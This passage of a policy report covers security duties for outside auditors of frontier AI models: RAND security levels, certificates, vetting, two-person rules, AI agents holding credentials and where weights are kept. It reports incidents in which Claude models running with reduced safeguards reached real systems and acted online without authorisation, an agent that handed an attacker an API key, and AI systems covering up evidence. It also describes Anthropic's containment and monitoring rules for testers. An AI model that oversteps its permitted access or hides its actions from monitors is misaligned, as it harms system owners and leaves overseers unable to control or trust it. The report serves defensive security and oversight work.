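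A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack indiscriminately. An organisation at this level requires a second proof of identity at login, restricts and logs access to sensitive files, keeps its software reasonably up to date and gives new employees basic security training. RAND considers this enough only against the most trivial attackers.

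A system at SL2 can probably stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target. The organisation keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy on its network. Staff use physical security keys for sensitive actions, and outsiders review the defences. SL2 does not cover dishonest insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

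SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, organised cybercriminals and industrial spies. Few people have access to the weights, and those who do must work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, automated systems look for unusual behaviour, and there are two independent layers of security in case one fails. The organisation also pays an elite outside team to attack it, and gives that team its designs and code.

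A developer at SL3 would not let its own researchers copy the weights freely, so it could hardly give an auditor a copy to take away unless the auditor had similar controls. Other SL3 measures could obstruct the audit itself, such as limits on how many requests one account can make and rules against using the model in ways that bypass monitoring or constraints. An auditor testing a model with its filters off would need exceptions to these measures, and the developer would have to monitor their use closely.

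A system at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than 100 such operations a year. An organisation at this level isolates the machines that store the weights, bans other devices nearby and uses hardware to protect its monitoring logs from tampering. Where possible, it also uses confidential computing, which runs software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read.

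Another SL4 measure is hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were 10 kilobytes a second, an auditor could still receive more than a thousand words of output every second, but a thief would need over six years to copy two terabytes. Shrinking the file to 500 gigabytes first would cut this to about 19 months. A full set of gradients has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model and would take about as long to copy. The auditor would therefore have to analyse the gradients where the model runs and take away only the results.

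SL5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND describes dedicated teams that tailor their research and methods to a single target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, and claims only that SL5 "could plausibly" stop them.

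RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so the judgements behind SL4 and SL5 are less certain. RAND also rated attackers' abilities as they stood in 2024. Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If so, measures that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may no longer be enough.

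### The level developers have reached

Matching a developer's security means little if the developer's own security is poor, and outsiders have little evidence of how good it is. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that developers' actual security levels were not public. The speaker also said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, although this would probably become rarer. A developer that allowed this would not meet RAND's list for SL2. The speaker did not name a company, so the remark shows only that an informed outsider believed such lapses still happened.

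There is better evidence that nobody has reached SL5. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach it, and Thiergart and colleagues published the first version of their SL5 standard only in May 2026.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives a more specific account of one developer's security. In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company then reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. These changes resemble parts of SL3, but Anthropic did not say which RAND level it had reached. Anthropic often emphasises security,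 yet the fact that it made these changes in 2026 suggests that its earlier protection had gaps.

Parity therefore needs a minimum. An auditor with custody of the weights should meet the developer's actual security level or the level that the model's dangers call for, whichever is higher. If the developer falls short of what the dangers call for, its own security is inadequate and should not set the standard for everyone else who handles the model.

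### What security certificates show

Auditors often point to certificates as evidence of their security. The two best known are SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

SOC 2 is a type of report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. Companies often call the result a certification, but strictly it is the accountant's opinion.

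For a Type I report, the accountant considers whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose an auditor's rules require it to close a person's accounts within a day of their leaving. The accountant would check that a suitable procedure exists for a Type I report, and for a Type II report would also take a sample of people who left and check when the auditor closed their accounts.

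ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To meet it, an organisation identifies its risks, decides how to deal with them, and explains which controls from the standard's list it has adopted or left out. A certification body checks that the organisation has this system and follows it. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year.

None of these shows that an organisation could keep out a state. The organisation designs many of the controls itself and decides which systems the examination covers, so a valid certificate could cover the office network but leave out the cluster that holds the weights. The examiners mostly study documents and samples of records. They do not spend months trying to break in with unpublished software flaws, bribed employees or tampered equipment, all of which RAND expects a capable state to consider.

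RAND includes outside standards in its scale, but only as single items in much longer lists. At SL2, for example, it asks developers to follow a framework for secure software development from NIST, the US standards institute. At SL3, it lists NIST SP 800-171, a set of US rules for contractors holding sensitive government information, and suggests later adopting the top level of the US Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors. An organisation that met both SL3 standards would still have to complete the rest of the SL3 list.

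Certificates are more useful as evidence that an auditor follows basic security practices consistently. A Type II report is better evidence of this than a Type I report, because rules often fail in everyday use. METR already had a Type I report when a thief took its API key from a researcher's personal server in March 2026.

### What METR and Apollo Research disclose

In February 2026, before either of its incidents, METR published a fairly detailed description of its security. Much of the description concerns what people say and write. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, and begins the names of documents and chat channels with the level. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on an evaluation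 can generate or read the model's outputs, and each evaluation has its own private copy of the analysis code.

METR also lists mistakes that are easy to make. Someone might put a secret in the title of a calendar event, which then appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Someone might confirm that METR does not have access to one model, and so let a listener narrow down which one it does have. Employees may reveal information by betting on public prediction markets. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

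These precautions matter even if an auditor never holds weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the techniques and know-how behind AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting this knowledge. An auditor might therefore need strong protection for a developer's training methods and only moderate protection for its own stored data.

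METR's technical measures are easier to compare with RAND's security scale for model weights. METR does not claim a RAND level, so the comparison below is an inference from public descriptions, and some measures may be stronger or weaker in practice than they appear.

| METR's published measure | Nearest RAND level | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Staff log in with FIDO2, a method that resists stolen passwords and fake login pages | SL2 | Little |
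| Most services accept only approved devices, and METR controls which applications run on its computers | SL2 to SL3 | How METR handles exceptions |
| Staff reach models through private networks, with a separate permission check on each request | SL2 to SL3 | Whether the interface would prevent someone copying weights |
| METR collects logs centrally and software looks for suspicious activity | SL3 in part | Whether anyone also reviews sensitive activity by hand |
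| METR tests and audits its security at least once a year | SL2 | SL3 calls for continual testing and a well-funded elite team |
| METR checks backgrounds and references and limits who can see each project | SL3 in part | Whether it has a full programme against dishonest insiders |

On this evidence, METR had much of what RAND lists for SL2 and some of what it lists for SL3. METR mentions none of the characteristic SL4 measures, such as isolated weight storage or hardware limits on outgoing data. However, it describes how it protects access to models and confidential information, not how it would store a developer's weights, so the comparison does not show whether it could be trusted to hold them.

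An auditor guarding model weights would need to block large transfers automatically, because investigating them afterwards would be too late. METR's automated system escalates alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours, though someone might well respond to the first alert sooner. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours.

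Apollo Research discloses less. Its undated policy, written when it was an early-stage organisation, says that everyone involved should be covered by confidentiality agreements and that as few people as practical should see sensitive information. Its researchers might see a system labelled only "model 1" and not know which company made it. Projects are classed as public, private or secret, and are secret by default unless someone makes the case for sharing them. Apollo Research declines to discuss its information security in public, so outsiders cannot place it on RAND's scale.

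Apollo Research argues that this secrecy is obviously sensible, and some details would help an attacker. But METR published a useful outline without revealing its exact configuration. If an auditor does not want to publish even an outline, it could show the details to an independent assessor and publish the assessor's conclusion.

Apollo Research proposes ways to run tests that need a model's internals without taking custody of the weights. Its staff could work under constant watch in a room at the developer's premises with no network connection, or the developer could run Apollo's tests itself under some form of outside supervision. A young auditor can offer these arrangements long before it could build an SL3 facility. The second requires more trust in the developer, which would be testing its own claims.

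### Who should be responsible for what

Hurel and colleagues propose controls for weaponisation and for every risk category except model manipulation. They divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures. The table lists the main ones.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Protected hardware for work on weights; an environment that prevents exports | Session logs and reviews; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
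| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments; interfaces limited to the agreed task | Access only for people who need it; review of query patterns | Limits on competing use; a ban on collecting outputs for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Fine-tuning inside a sandbox | Time-limited testing; coordinated disclosure | Agreements on responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of auditors; a plan for disclosing dangerous capabilities | A deadline in hours for reporting dangerous findings; protection for good-faith research |
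| Accidental exposure | Software that prevents data loss | Training; a procedure for unexpected discoveries | Notification of incidents; shared security standards |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys; minimum necessary permissions | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Notification of breaches; a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular access checks; a checklist for ending access | End dates; identification of dormant accounts |

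Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for every technical measure and for the procedural controls on capability reconstruction. The developer and the auditor share responsibility for all the other measures, so none falls to the auditor alone.

This makes sense if the developer runs the model and lets the auditor in. The developer can then make accounts expire, block exports and restrict fine-tuning without relying on the auditor's computers. It makes less sense if the auditor has custody of the weights, because the developer cannot manage the auditor's hardware. The auditor would then be mainly responsible for the technical column, and the developer would check the auditor's work before sending the weights.

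Some security duties should belong to the auditor even when it doesn't hold the weights, because only the auditor can stop its researchers from pasting results into a personal account or leaving an access key on a private server. If the two sides share responsibility for a measure, each could assume the other has dealt with it, so a contract should name one party for each measure.

The most important proposal for auditors is a mandatory assessment of their security before they receive access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, takes a similar view. It says assessors must first show that they can handle privileged access responsibly. It calls for strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and strong access controls. Where an assessor may receive a model with fewer safeguards, it also calls for "sufficient security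 guarantees". It recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

The Forum does not name a certificate or security level that would satisfy these conditions, which leaves developers a great deal of discretion. A developer could sincerely judge an auditor unprepared, or say so only to keep out a likely critic. A published threshold would make it harder to disguise a commercial decision as a security one.

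Evaluators have begun writing standards for themselves. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities and safeguards, says its practices expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio presents its practices mainly as a way to ensure transparency and integrity. A useful audit requires an honest and independent auditor, but such an auditor may still have insecure servers.

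### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

The most specific recent requirements came after accidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

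Anthropic paused hacking evaluations of unreleased models by outside organisations. It then asked every organisation testing such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and resumed the evaluations with those practices in place.

1. The tester runs the evaluation in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's interface. It keeps the access keys outside the sandbox and verifies the arrangement before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.
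2. Before the evaluation, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The tester also confirms that the task is solvable, because models often look for another route when a task is impossible or the target is offline.
3. The tester states the permitted targets and actions in every prompt. It writes limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If it merely told the model that there was no internet access, and this turned out to be false, the model might conclude that the real systems it found were part of the exercise.
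4. A monitoring program follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test. If the model goes beyond its task, the program alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. RAND had listed two independent security layers as an SL3 measure two years earlier. Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", so it was not watching the auditor's environment, which was a weak point.

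These rules cover how to contain a model, not how to store its weights. The first rule is written for a tester who uses an interface to reach a model running elsewhere, so it does not cover an auditor who holds the weights. In the biology audit, the model needs no tools, so the rule on access keys is the main one that still applies.

### The cost of compliance

The obvious objection to high security standards is that they would leave audits to governments and large firms. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so excluding even a handful could noticeably reduce the choice of auditors. High standards could also exclude nonprofits and academics, who tend to depend less on developers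 for fees.

Public cost figures for auditors are scarce, and neither Hurel and colleagues nor the Forum provides any, so the estimate here is rough. RAND's SL2 measures include having qualified security staff constantly available. If that means one person on duty at all times, covering 168 hours a week at 40 hours each takes just over four people, or at least five after allowing for holidays and illness. If each cost $200,000 a year, five would cost the auditor $1 million annually before it bought any equipment. By comparison, the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit is $300,000 to $600,000.

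An auditor could reduce this cost by hiring an outside monitoring company or having staff on call, though a monitoring company would be one more organisation to trust. SL3 would cost considerably more because of the dedicated machines and the elite team of attackers. For SL4 the auditor would also need isolated facilities and specialised hardware.

In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, which gives some idea of the effort a developer needs. That may be more people than a small nonprofit auditor employs. But Anthropic had to protect a huge, fast-changing system that served customers, trained new models and ran large numbers of AI agents. An auditor with one model on an isolated cluster would have far less to defend.

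The objection is persuasive against applying one high standard to every audit. It is weaker against a high standard only for auditors that hold the weights, because Hurel and colleagues already include proportionality among their principles, and an auditor that only sends prompts does not need secure storage for weights. The table applies this proportional approach to the biology audit. Its duties are a suggested reading of the RAND and RUSI measures, and each row adds to the duties in the row above.

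| What the auditor does | What a thief could gain from the auditor | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sends questions and prompts to the developer's servers | Use of the account; prompts that defeat safeguards | Hardware login keys, approved devices, alerts for unusual use, fast cancellation of access |
| Fine-tunes a copy on the developer's servers | Use of a model with restored hazardous knowledge; the data and settings that restored it | A small named team, an isolated workspace, encrypted records, accounts that expire when the work ends |
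| Studies activations and gradients on the developer's servers | Technical secrets and possibly parts of the model | Raw data stays with the developer; strict rules for conversations, notes and screens |
| Stores the weights | The complete model | The full RAND level required for the model, confirmed by an independent team before delivery |

A careful nonprofit could plausibly meet the duties in the first two rows. An academic could contribute to the third by working in the developer's environment, without bringing university computers up to the same standard. For custody, a SOC 2 Type II report would be a reasonable starting requirement but far from sufficient. The auditor needs SL3 to stop organised criminals and insiders, and SL4 to stop the ordinary operations of capable states. Neither METR nor Apollo Research has published evidence of having reached SL4.

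This compromise depends on developers offering deep access on their own systems. If a developer refused to allow fine-tuning through an interface and also required SL4 of anyone who wanted a copy of the weights, small auditors could test only by prompting the model, which cannot show whether the knowledge is gone. A duty on auditors to protect weights would need a matching duty on developers to let auditors test the model without holding a copy.

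The biology audit also makes the security level harder to choose. The developer might want to protect the model less strictly because it has removed the hazardous knowledge, but that is the claim the auditor is there to test. RAND suggests that organisations could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. On that basis, both the developer and the auditor should protect the model as though the knowledge were still there. If fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, they should keep that protection in place after the audit, whatever the developer had announced.

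## Who may be allowed near the weights?

Login keys and isolated networks mainly keep out people who don't have permission to enter, but an insider already has it. A researcher whose job is to fine-tune the trillion-parameter model can misuse that access without breaking in. Until they copy something, their activity may look just like an honest colleague's.

Insiders act for different reasons. Some want money, or a senior job at a rival, as Ding apparently did when he took Google's secrets. A foreign intelligence service may recruit a researcher or threaten relatives who live in its territory. Others may leak the weights out of conviction, for example that everyone should have them. Records reveal only some of these motives. A credit report may show heavy debts, but no database will show a recent threat to a researcher's parents.

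Thieves are also rare, so even a fairly accurate check can flag mostly honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 intends to steal, and that a check flags 80% of thieves and 5% of honest people. Out of 10,000 applicants, it would flag eight of the ten thieves and about 500 honest people, so fewer than two in every 100 people flagged would be thieves. The same problem arises whenever thieves are much rarer than false alarms. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask an applicant more questions, but not to reject them outright.

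### What each check can find

The table lists the checks from the easiest to the most demanding. The times are typical and vary by country.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses | Time | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and references | False names, invented jobs, misconduct that a former employer will describe | A real person with a good record and a hidden motive | Days to two weeks | Any employer |
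| Criminal and financial records | Convictions, bankruptcies, sometimes debts | People nobody has caught; many foreign records | Days to a few weeks | An employer or screening firm, within privacy and employment law |
| Conflict-of-interest declaration | Shares, second jobs, family ties | Whatever the person hides or does not regard as a conflict | Hours, then regular updates | The auditor, which can confirm the result to the developer |
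| Continuing review | New debts, new jobs, access that someone no longer needs | Changes that leave no record, such as coercion | As long as access lasts | The employer; for cleared staff, also the government |
| Government clearance | Links in intelligence files, foreign contacts, detailed finances | A convincing liar; someone recruited later | Weeks to many months | Only a government, for a sponsored person |

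METR runs background and reference checks and trains each new employee individually in confidentiality, including the mock questioning described earlier. This training helps honest people avoid slips, but it would not expose a thief, who could easily pass the exercise.

The law limits the background checks a private auditor can run. In the UK, any employer can ask an applicant for a basic criminal record check, which takes up to 14 days and shows only convictions that the law still treats as current. In the US, an employer that uses a screening firm needs the applicant's written permission and must share the report before rejecting them because of it. California and Illinois, among other states, restrict the use of credit histories in hiring. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Researchers who have lived in several countries are particularly hard to check, because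 a missing foreign record looks the same as a clean one.

Published conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with bias. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and rules out fees that depend on the result. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of those companies' models.

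Conflict-of-interest rules address the danger that an auditor will be too lenient with a developer. Someone who might steal the weights is more likely to have an interest in one of the developer's competitors. For example, a researcher might own no shares in the developer being audited but be negotiating a job with a rival. A declaration of interests written for security should therefore cover competitors, job offers and consulting work, as well as the company under audit.

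Disclosure forms don't capture some conflicts of interest. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence from Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. METR says it takes no funding from the major developers. A shared outlook is not evidence of bias or of a security risk, and screening people for their opinions would create a different problem.

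Vetting also goes out of date. Someone who had no debts or rival job offers when they joined may have both two years later. METR reviews its staff's access periodically, mainly to catch permissions that its usual procedures for granting and removing access have missed. Anthropic applies a similar idea to whole organisations. According to Clubic, it gives newer evaluators less access at first while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

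### Government clearance

A government can consult intelligence files that no employer can see. The UK has three main levels of national security vetting. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) covers criminal and security service records. Security Check (SC) clearance adds a review of the applicant's finances. Developed Vetting (DV) adds a long personal interview, a closer financial examination and enquiries among people who know the applicant.

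The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that vetting depends on the role and that some roles need none. It usually expects at least two years of recent UK residence for a Counter-Terrorist Check or Security Check (SC), and at least ten for Developed Vetting (DV). Individual posts can be stricter. AISI's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* makes appointment conditional on SC clearance, gives five years as the normal period of residence, and includes possible DV later. Someone overseeing the biology audit at AISI might face similar requirements.

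The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, a federal agency, so general federal rules apply to its employees. New employees undergo a background investigation, and most civil-service jobs are open only to US citizens. Jobs that involve classified information also require a clearance.

Clearances can take longer than an audit. An AL1 evaluation might last only 20 business days. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the government's vetting agency often missed its targets of 25 days for SC and 95 days for DV. In 2004 the US Congress set a goal of deciding 90% of applications within an average of 60 days, but top-secret cases were taking roughly eight months in late 2024. If a developer insisted on clearances, the auditor would need a pool of cleared staff before the contract began.

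In both countries, a private auditor's staff can get clearance only if a government body or an approved contractor sponsors them, normally because the work involves government secrets. In the US, applicants must also normally be citizens. A commercial model's weights are company property and not usually classified, so a developer's wish for cleared auditors would not be enough to qualify them. Research bodies outside government do sometimes need cleared staff. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post that required eligibility for DV. But a small nonprofit without a government sponsor could not meet a rule that required everyone to be cleared.

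Even the most thorough vetting sometimes fails. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. Vetting makes it harder for a known agent to get in, but it is much less reliable against someone who changes sides after being cleared.

### Working for two developers

An honest auditor can still carry secrets between clients. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Developers also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work. Reuters based its account of these private talks on unnamed sources and described a proposal that had not been agreed.

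The effect of a ban on working with competing developers would depend on whether it applied to people or to organisations. METR's *Updates* lists a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October 2026 and, two days later, the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November. METR already had a team embedded at Anthropic. A ban on organisations would have forced METR to choose between the two developers, and the one it left would have lost one of the few experienced auditors.

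A ban on individuals is easier to justify, but it ties up scarce staff. METR has six people embedded at Anthropic, and its website lists 25 technical staff. If three developers each wanted a team of six that worked nowhere else, they would need 18 people, equal to nearly three-quarters of METR's listed technical staff.

METR uses an information barrier to separate its team embedded at Anthropic from the rest of its staff. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from the team because evaluators may work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

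Banks and law firms have long used similar barriers. Because a promise of silence isn't enough, each team needs its own storage, chat channels and member list, and software has to enforce the separation, as METR's does for model outputs. METR also tells staff not to make sweeping comparisons between developers in conversation. Saying that no other developer comes close to one company's abilities could reveal something about an unreleased model, even without naming it.

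Managers are the hardest to place. A director who reviews reports from teams embedded at two developers learns secrets from both, even if the teams themselves are kept apart. An auditor could give each team its own senior reviewer and show the director only the conclusions. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but developers would lose some of the benefit of hiring an experienced auditor. For example, if the biology team discovered that an unlearning method hid knowledge without removing it, colleagues auditing another developer would want to know. The auditor and developers should therefore agree in advance on how to share general safety lessons without revealing the details behind them.

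A ban on simultaneous work would not stop an evaluator from moving to a rival the following month. The auditor could keep that person off competing projects for six months or a year, so that the secrets lose some of their value. It would have less control over where they went after resigning. California, where several leading developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop former employees from joining a competitor. The duty of confidentiality would continue, but enforcing it would mean finding out what the person had told their new employer.

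### Nationality and export controls

A developer might also ask for auditors of a particular nationality, and US export controls sometimes give it a legal reason to do so. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If sending a certain technology to China required a licence, a developer in San Francisco would generally need a licence before showing it to a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, so the developer would not need a licence to show it to a Chinese citizen with a green card.

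In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule placing export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May, two days before most companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No control specific to model weights appears to have replaced it.

Other controls could still affect an audit. US rules restrict technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, although they generally exempt published information. The biology audit might involve unpublished laboratory methods, either in the auditor's fine-tuning data or in the answers of a model with restored knowledge. Some foreign team members might then need a licence. Developers may also hold controlled information about advanced chips, which the biology team has no reason to see. It is sensible to classify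 the material first and then check who may see each controlled item, because someone who cannot see one file may still be able to do most of the audit.

Discrimination law limits the citizenship and nationality requirements that developers and auditors can set for people with access to the weights. US employers generally may not prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum or recent green-card holders unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A private developer's own preference for an all-American team does not meet that exception. Rejecting someone because of their national origin can also break civil-rights law. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle claims that it had discriminated against non-citizens in its export-control checks. The UK's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, though it allows proportionate measures to protect national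 security.

A nationality rule would also exclude many capable people. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 came from China and 37% from the United States, using first degrees as a rough guide to origin. AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, though its nationality rules are stricter for non-technical roles.

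Nationality is some evidence of risk, because a government can pressure citizens whose families live under its control. But it can also pressure a US citizen with relatives there, and spies, such as Aldrich Ames, have often been citizens of the country they betrayed. A blanket ban on foreign nationals would turn away many honest researchers and still miss those cases.

### When a developer can refuse an auditor

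Whoever vets auditors must be able to reject them, and can use that power to keep out a critic. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with this problem for decades. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the agency proposes an inspector and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also object to an inspector it accepted earlier. If it objects, the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board.

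The state can therefore reject individual inspectors but not choose a different inspectorate. Even this limited power can do harm. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, who the IAEA said made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The agency condemned the decision but could not simply send them back.

AI developers have much more freedom: they select the organisation, negotiate its access and can decline to invite it again. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some evidence supports this concern. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that their judgement when drafting, editing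 and redacting the report was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

An auditor can feel this pressure even if no one makes a threat. If the biology team restores the hazardous knowledge and embarrasses the developer, the developer might later raise a security concern about the team's lead researcher. The concern could be genuine, but the developer might be unable to publish the evidence without harming the researcher's privacy, and outsiders then couldn't tell the concern from retaliation.

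A compromise could borrow from the IAEA's procedure. A developer could object to a named person on security grounds within a fixed period, and the auditor would choose the replacement. A third party, such as a government institute, could examine the reasons in confidence and publish the number of objections. The period would have to be much shorter than the IAEA's 30 days, which is longer than a typical short evaluation. The third party would also need the authority to overrule a weak objection. No institution has that authority over today's voluntary audits, so a developer that lost the argument could still cancel the audit.

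### Limiting what one person can do

Since vetting will miss some untrustworthy insiders, an auditor also has to limit the damage any of them could do. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their task requires. Suppose each person with access to the weights had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 14% with 30 people (1 − 0.995³⁰) and about 3% with six.

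In the biology audit, the person who writes the test questions does not need permission to fine-tune the model. The person who runs the fine-tuning does not need the developer's training recipe, and neither needs to create user accounts. Each permission should expire when its task ends. After its 2026 incidents, METR said it had shortened the life of its credentials and narrowed various permissions.

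Least privilege can also make an audit less useful, because auditors often learn what they need only after they start investigating. OpenAI's agreement with METR, for example, focuses the first assessment on a single large training run. Thezvi complains that none of the four assessments OpenAI announced that November checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. A narrow scope protects secrets but limits which problems the auditor can find. The biology team should have a quick way to request more access, with a deadline for the developer's answer and a public note if the developer refuses.

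A two-person rule gives better protection for the most dangerous actions. Two authorised people have to approve the action, so no insider can carry it out alone. The US military uses the rule for nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency extended it to system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance and wide technical access, took a large number of secret files.

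Suppose someone on the biology team wants to move the fine-tuned model to another machine.

1. The researcher submits a request that names the exact file, its destination and the reason for the move.
2. A second person, who does not report to the researcher, checks those details.
3. The system allows that one transfer, blocks any change to the file or destination, and then cancels the permission.

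The two-person rule should also cover creating accounts, changing export limits and switching off logs. Otherwise an administrator could create a second account and use it to approve their own request. If 1% of staff were dishonest, independently of each other, the chance that two randomly chosen people were both dishonest would be 0.01%. The real risk is higher, because friends can conspire and busy colleagues approve requests without reading them. The rule also doesn't protect secrets that people can remember.

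The auditor and developer could each supply one of the two approvers. This works well for moving weights, since both would be responsible for a loss. Requiring the developer's approval for test prompts or fine-tuning data would be a mistake, because the developer could then block the experiments most likely to refute its claim.

### AI agents that hold credentials

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to write code, run tests and read transcripts. An agent with a login is another insider, but it can't be given a background check. A good record in earlier tests is useful evidence, but a stranger may still be able to redirect the agent with a few sentences. In METR's March incident, the attacker obtained an API key by asking an agent for it.

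The safest arrangement is for the agent never to see the key. It can send each request to a separate program, which checks the request, adds the key and passes it on. An attacker who took over the agent could still misuse whatever the program allowed, but could not steal the key and use it elsewhere for weeks. Each agent should also have its own identity, a named person responsible for it, and a spending limit. If 50 agents share one researcher's login, investigators cannot tell from the records which of them copied a file.

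An agent should not count as the second person under a two-person rule. Two copies of the same model are likely to fall for the same trick, and a researcher who controls both could instruct one to approve the other's request. An agent can still usefully check a request for mistakes before a person decides, but it should not be able to alter the records of its own actions. METR argued in October 2026 that as AI systems begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, the tools used to observe them have become critical to security.

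The company that runs the agent matters too. If the biology team used a rival developer's model to analyse its results, the client's secrets could end up on the rival's servers. The rival could promise not to retain the data, which would reduce the risk, but the client would have to trust a competitor to keep that promise. Using the client's own model would avoid the transfer, but the client might be able to see the auditor's reasoning, and the model could be a poor judge of evidence about itself. An openly available model on an isolated machine avoids these problems, though it may be less capable. For work that involves the restored biology knowledge, the loss is probably worth accepting.

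## Where should the weights be kept during an audit?

Vetting and approval rules limit what an insider may do with the weights, but where the weights are kept affects how easily someone could break those rules. A researcher who can plug a drive into the auditor's server could copy the weights far more easily than one who sees only test results on a screen in the developer's office.

The table compares six possible arrangements.

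| Arrangement | Who controls the copy | What a thief would have to do | What the auditor can test | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on the auditor's machines | The auditor | Break into the auditor's systems or recruit one of its staff | Anything its hardware can run | That the developer sent the right weights |
| Developer's premises and devices | The developer | Get past the developer's defences, or recruit a visitor or employee | Whatever the developer's tools and permissions allow | The machine, the tools and the model |
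| Guarded room without outside connections | Whoever runs the room, probably the developer | Smuggle out a drive or camera footage | Anything the hardware inside can run | That the room contains the right model and honest machines |
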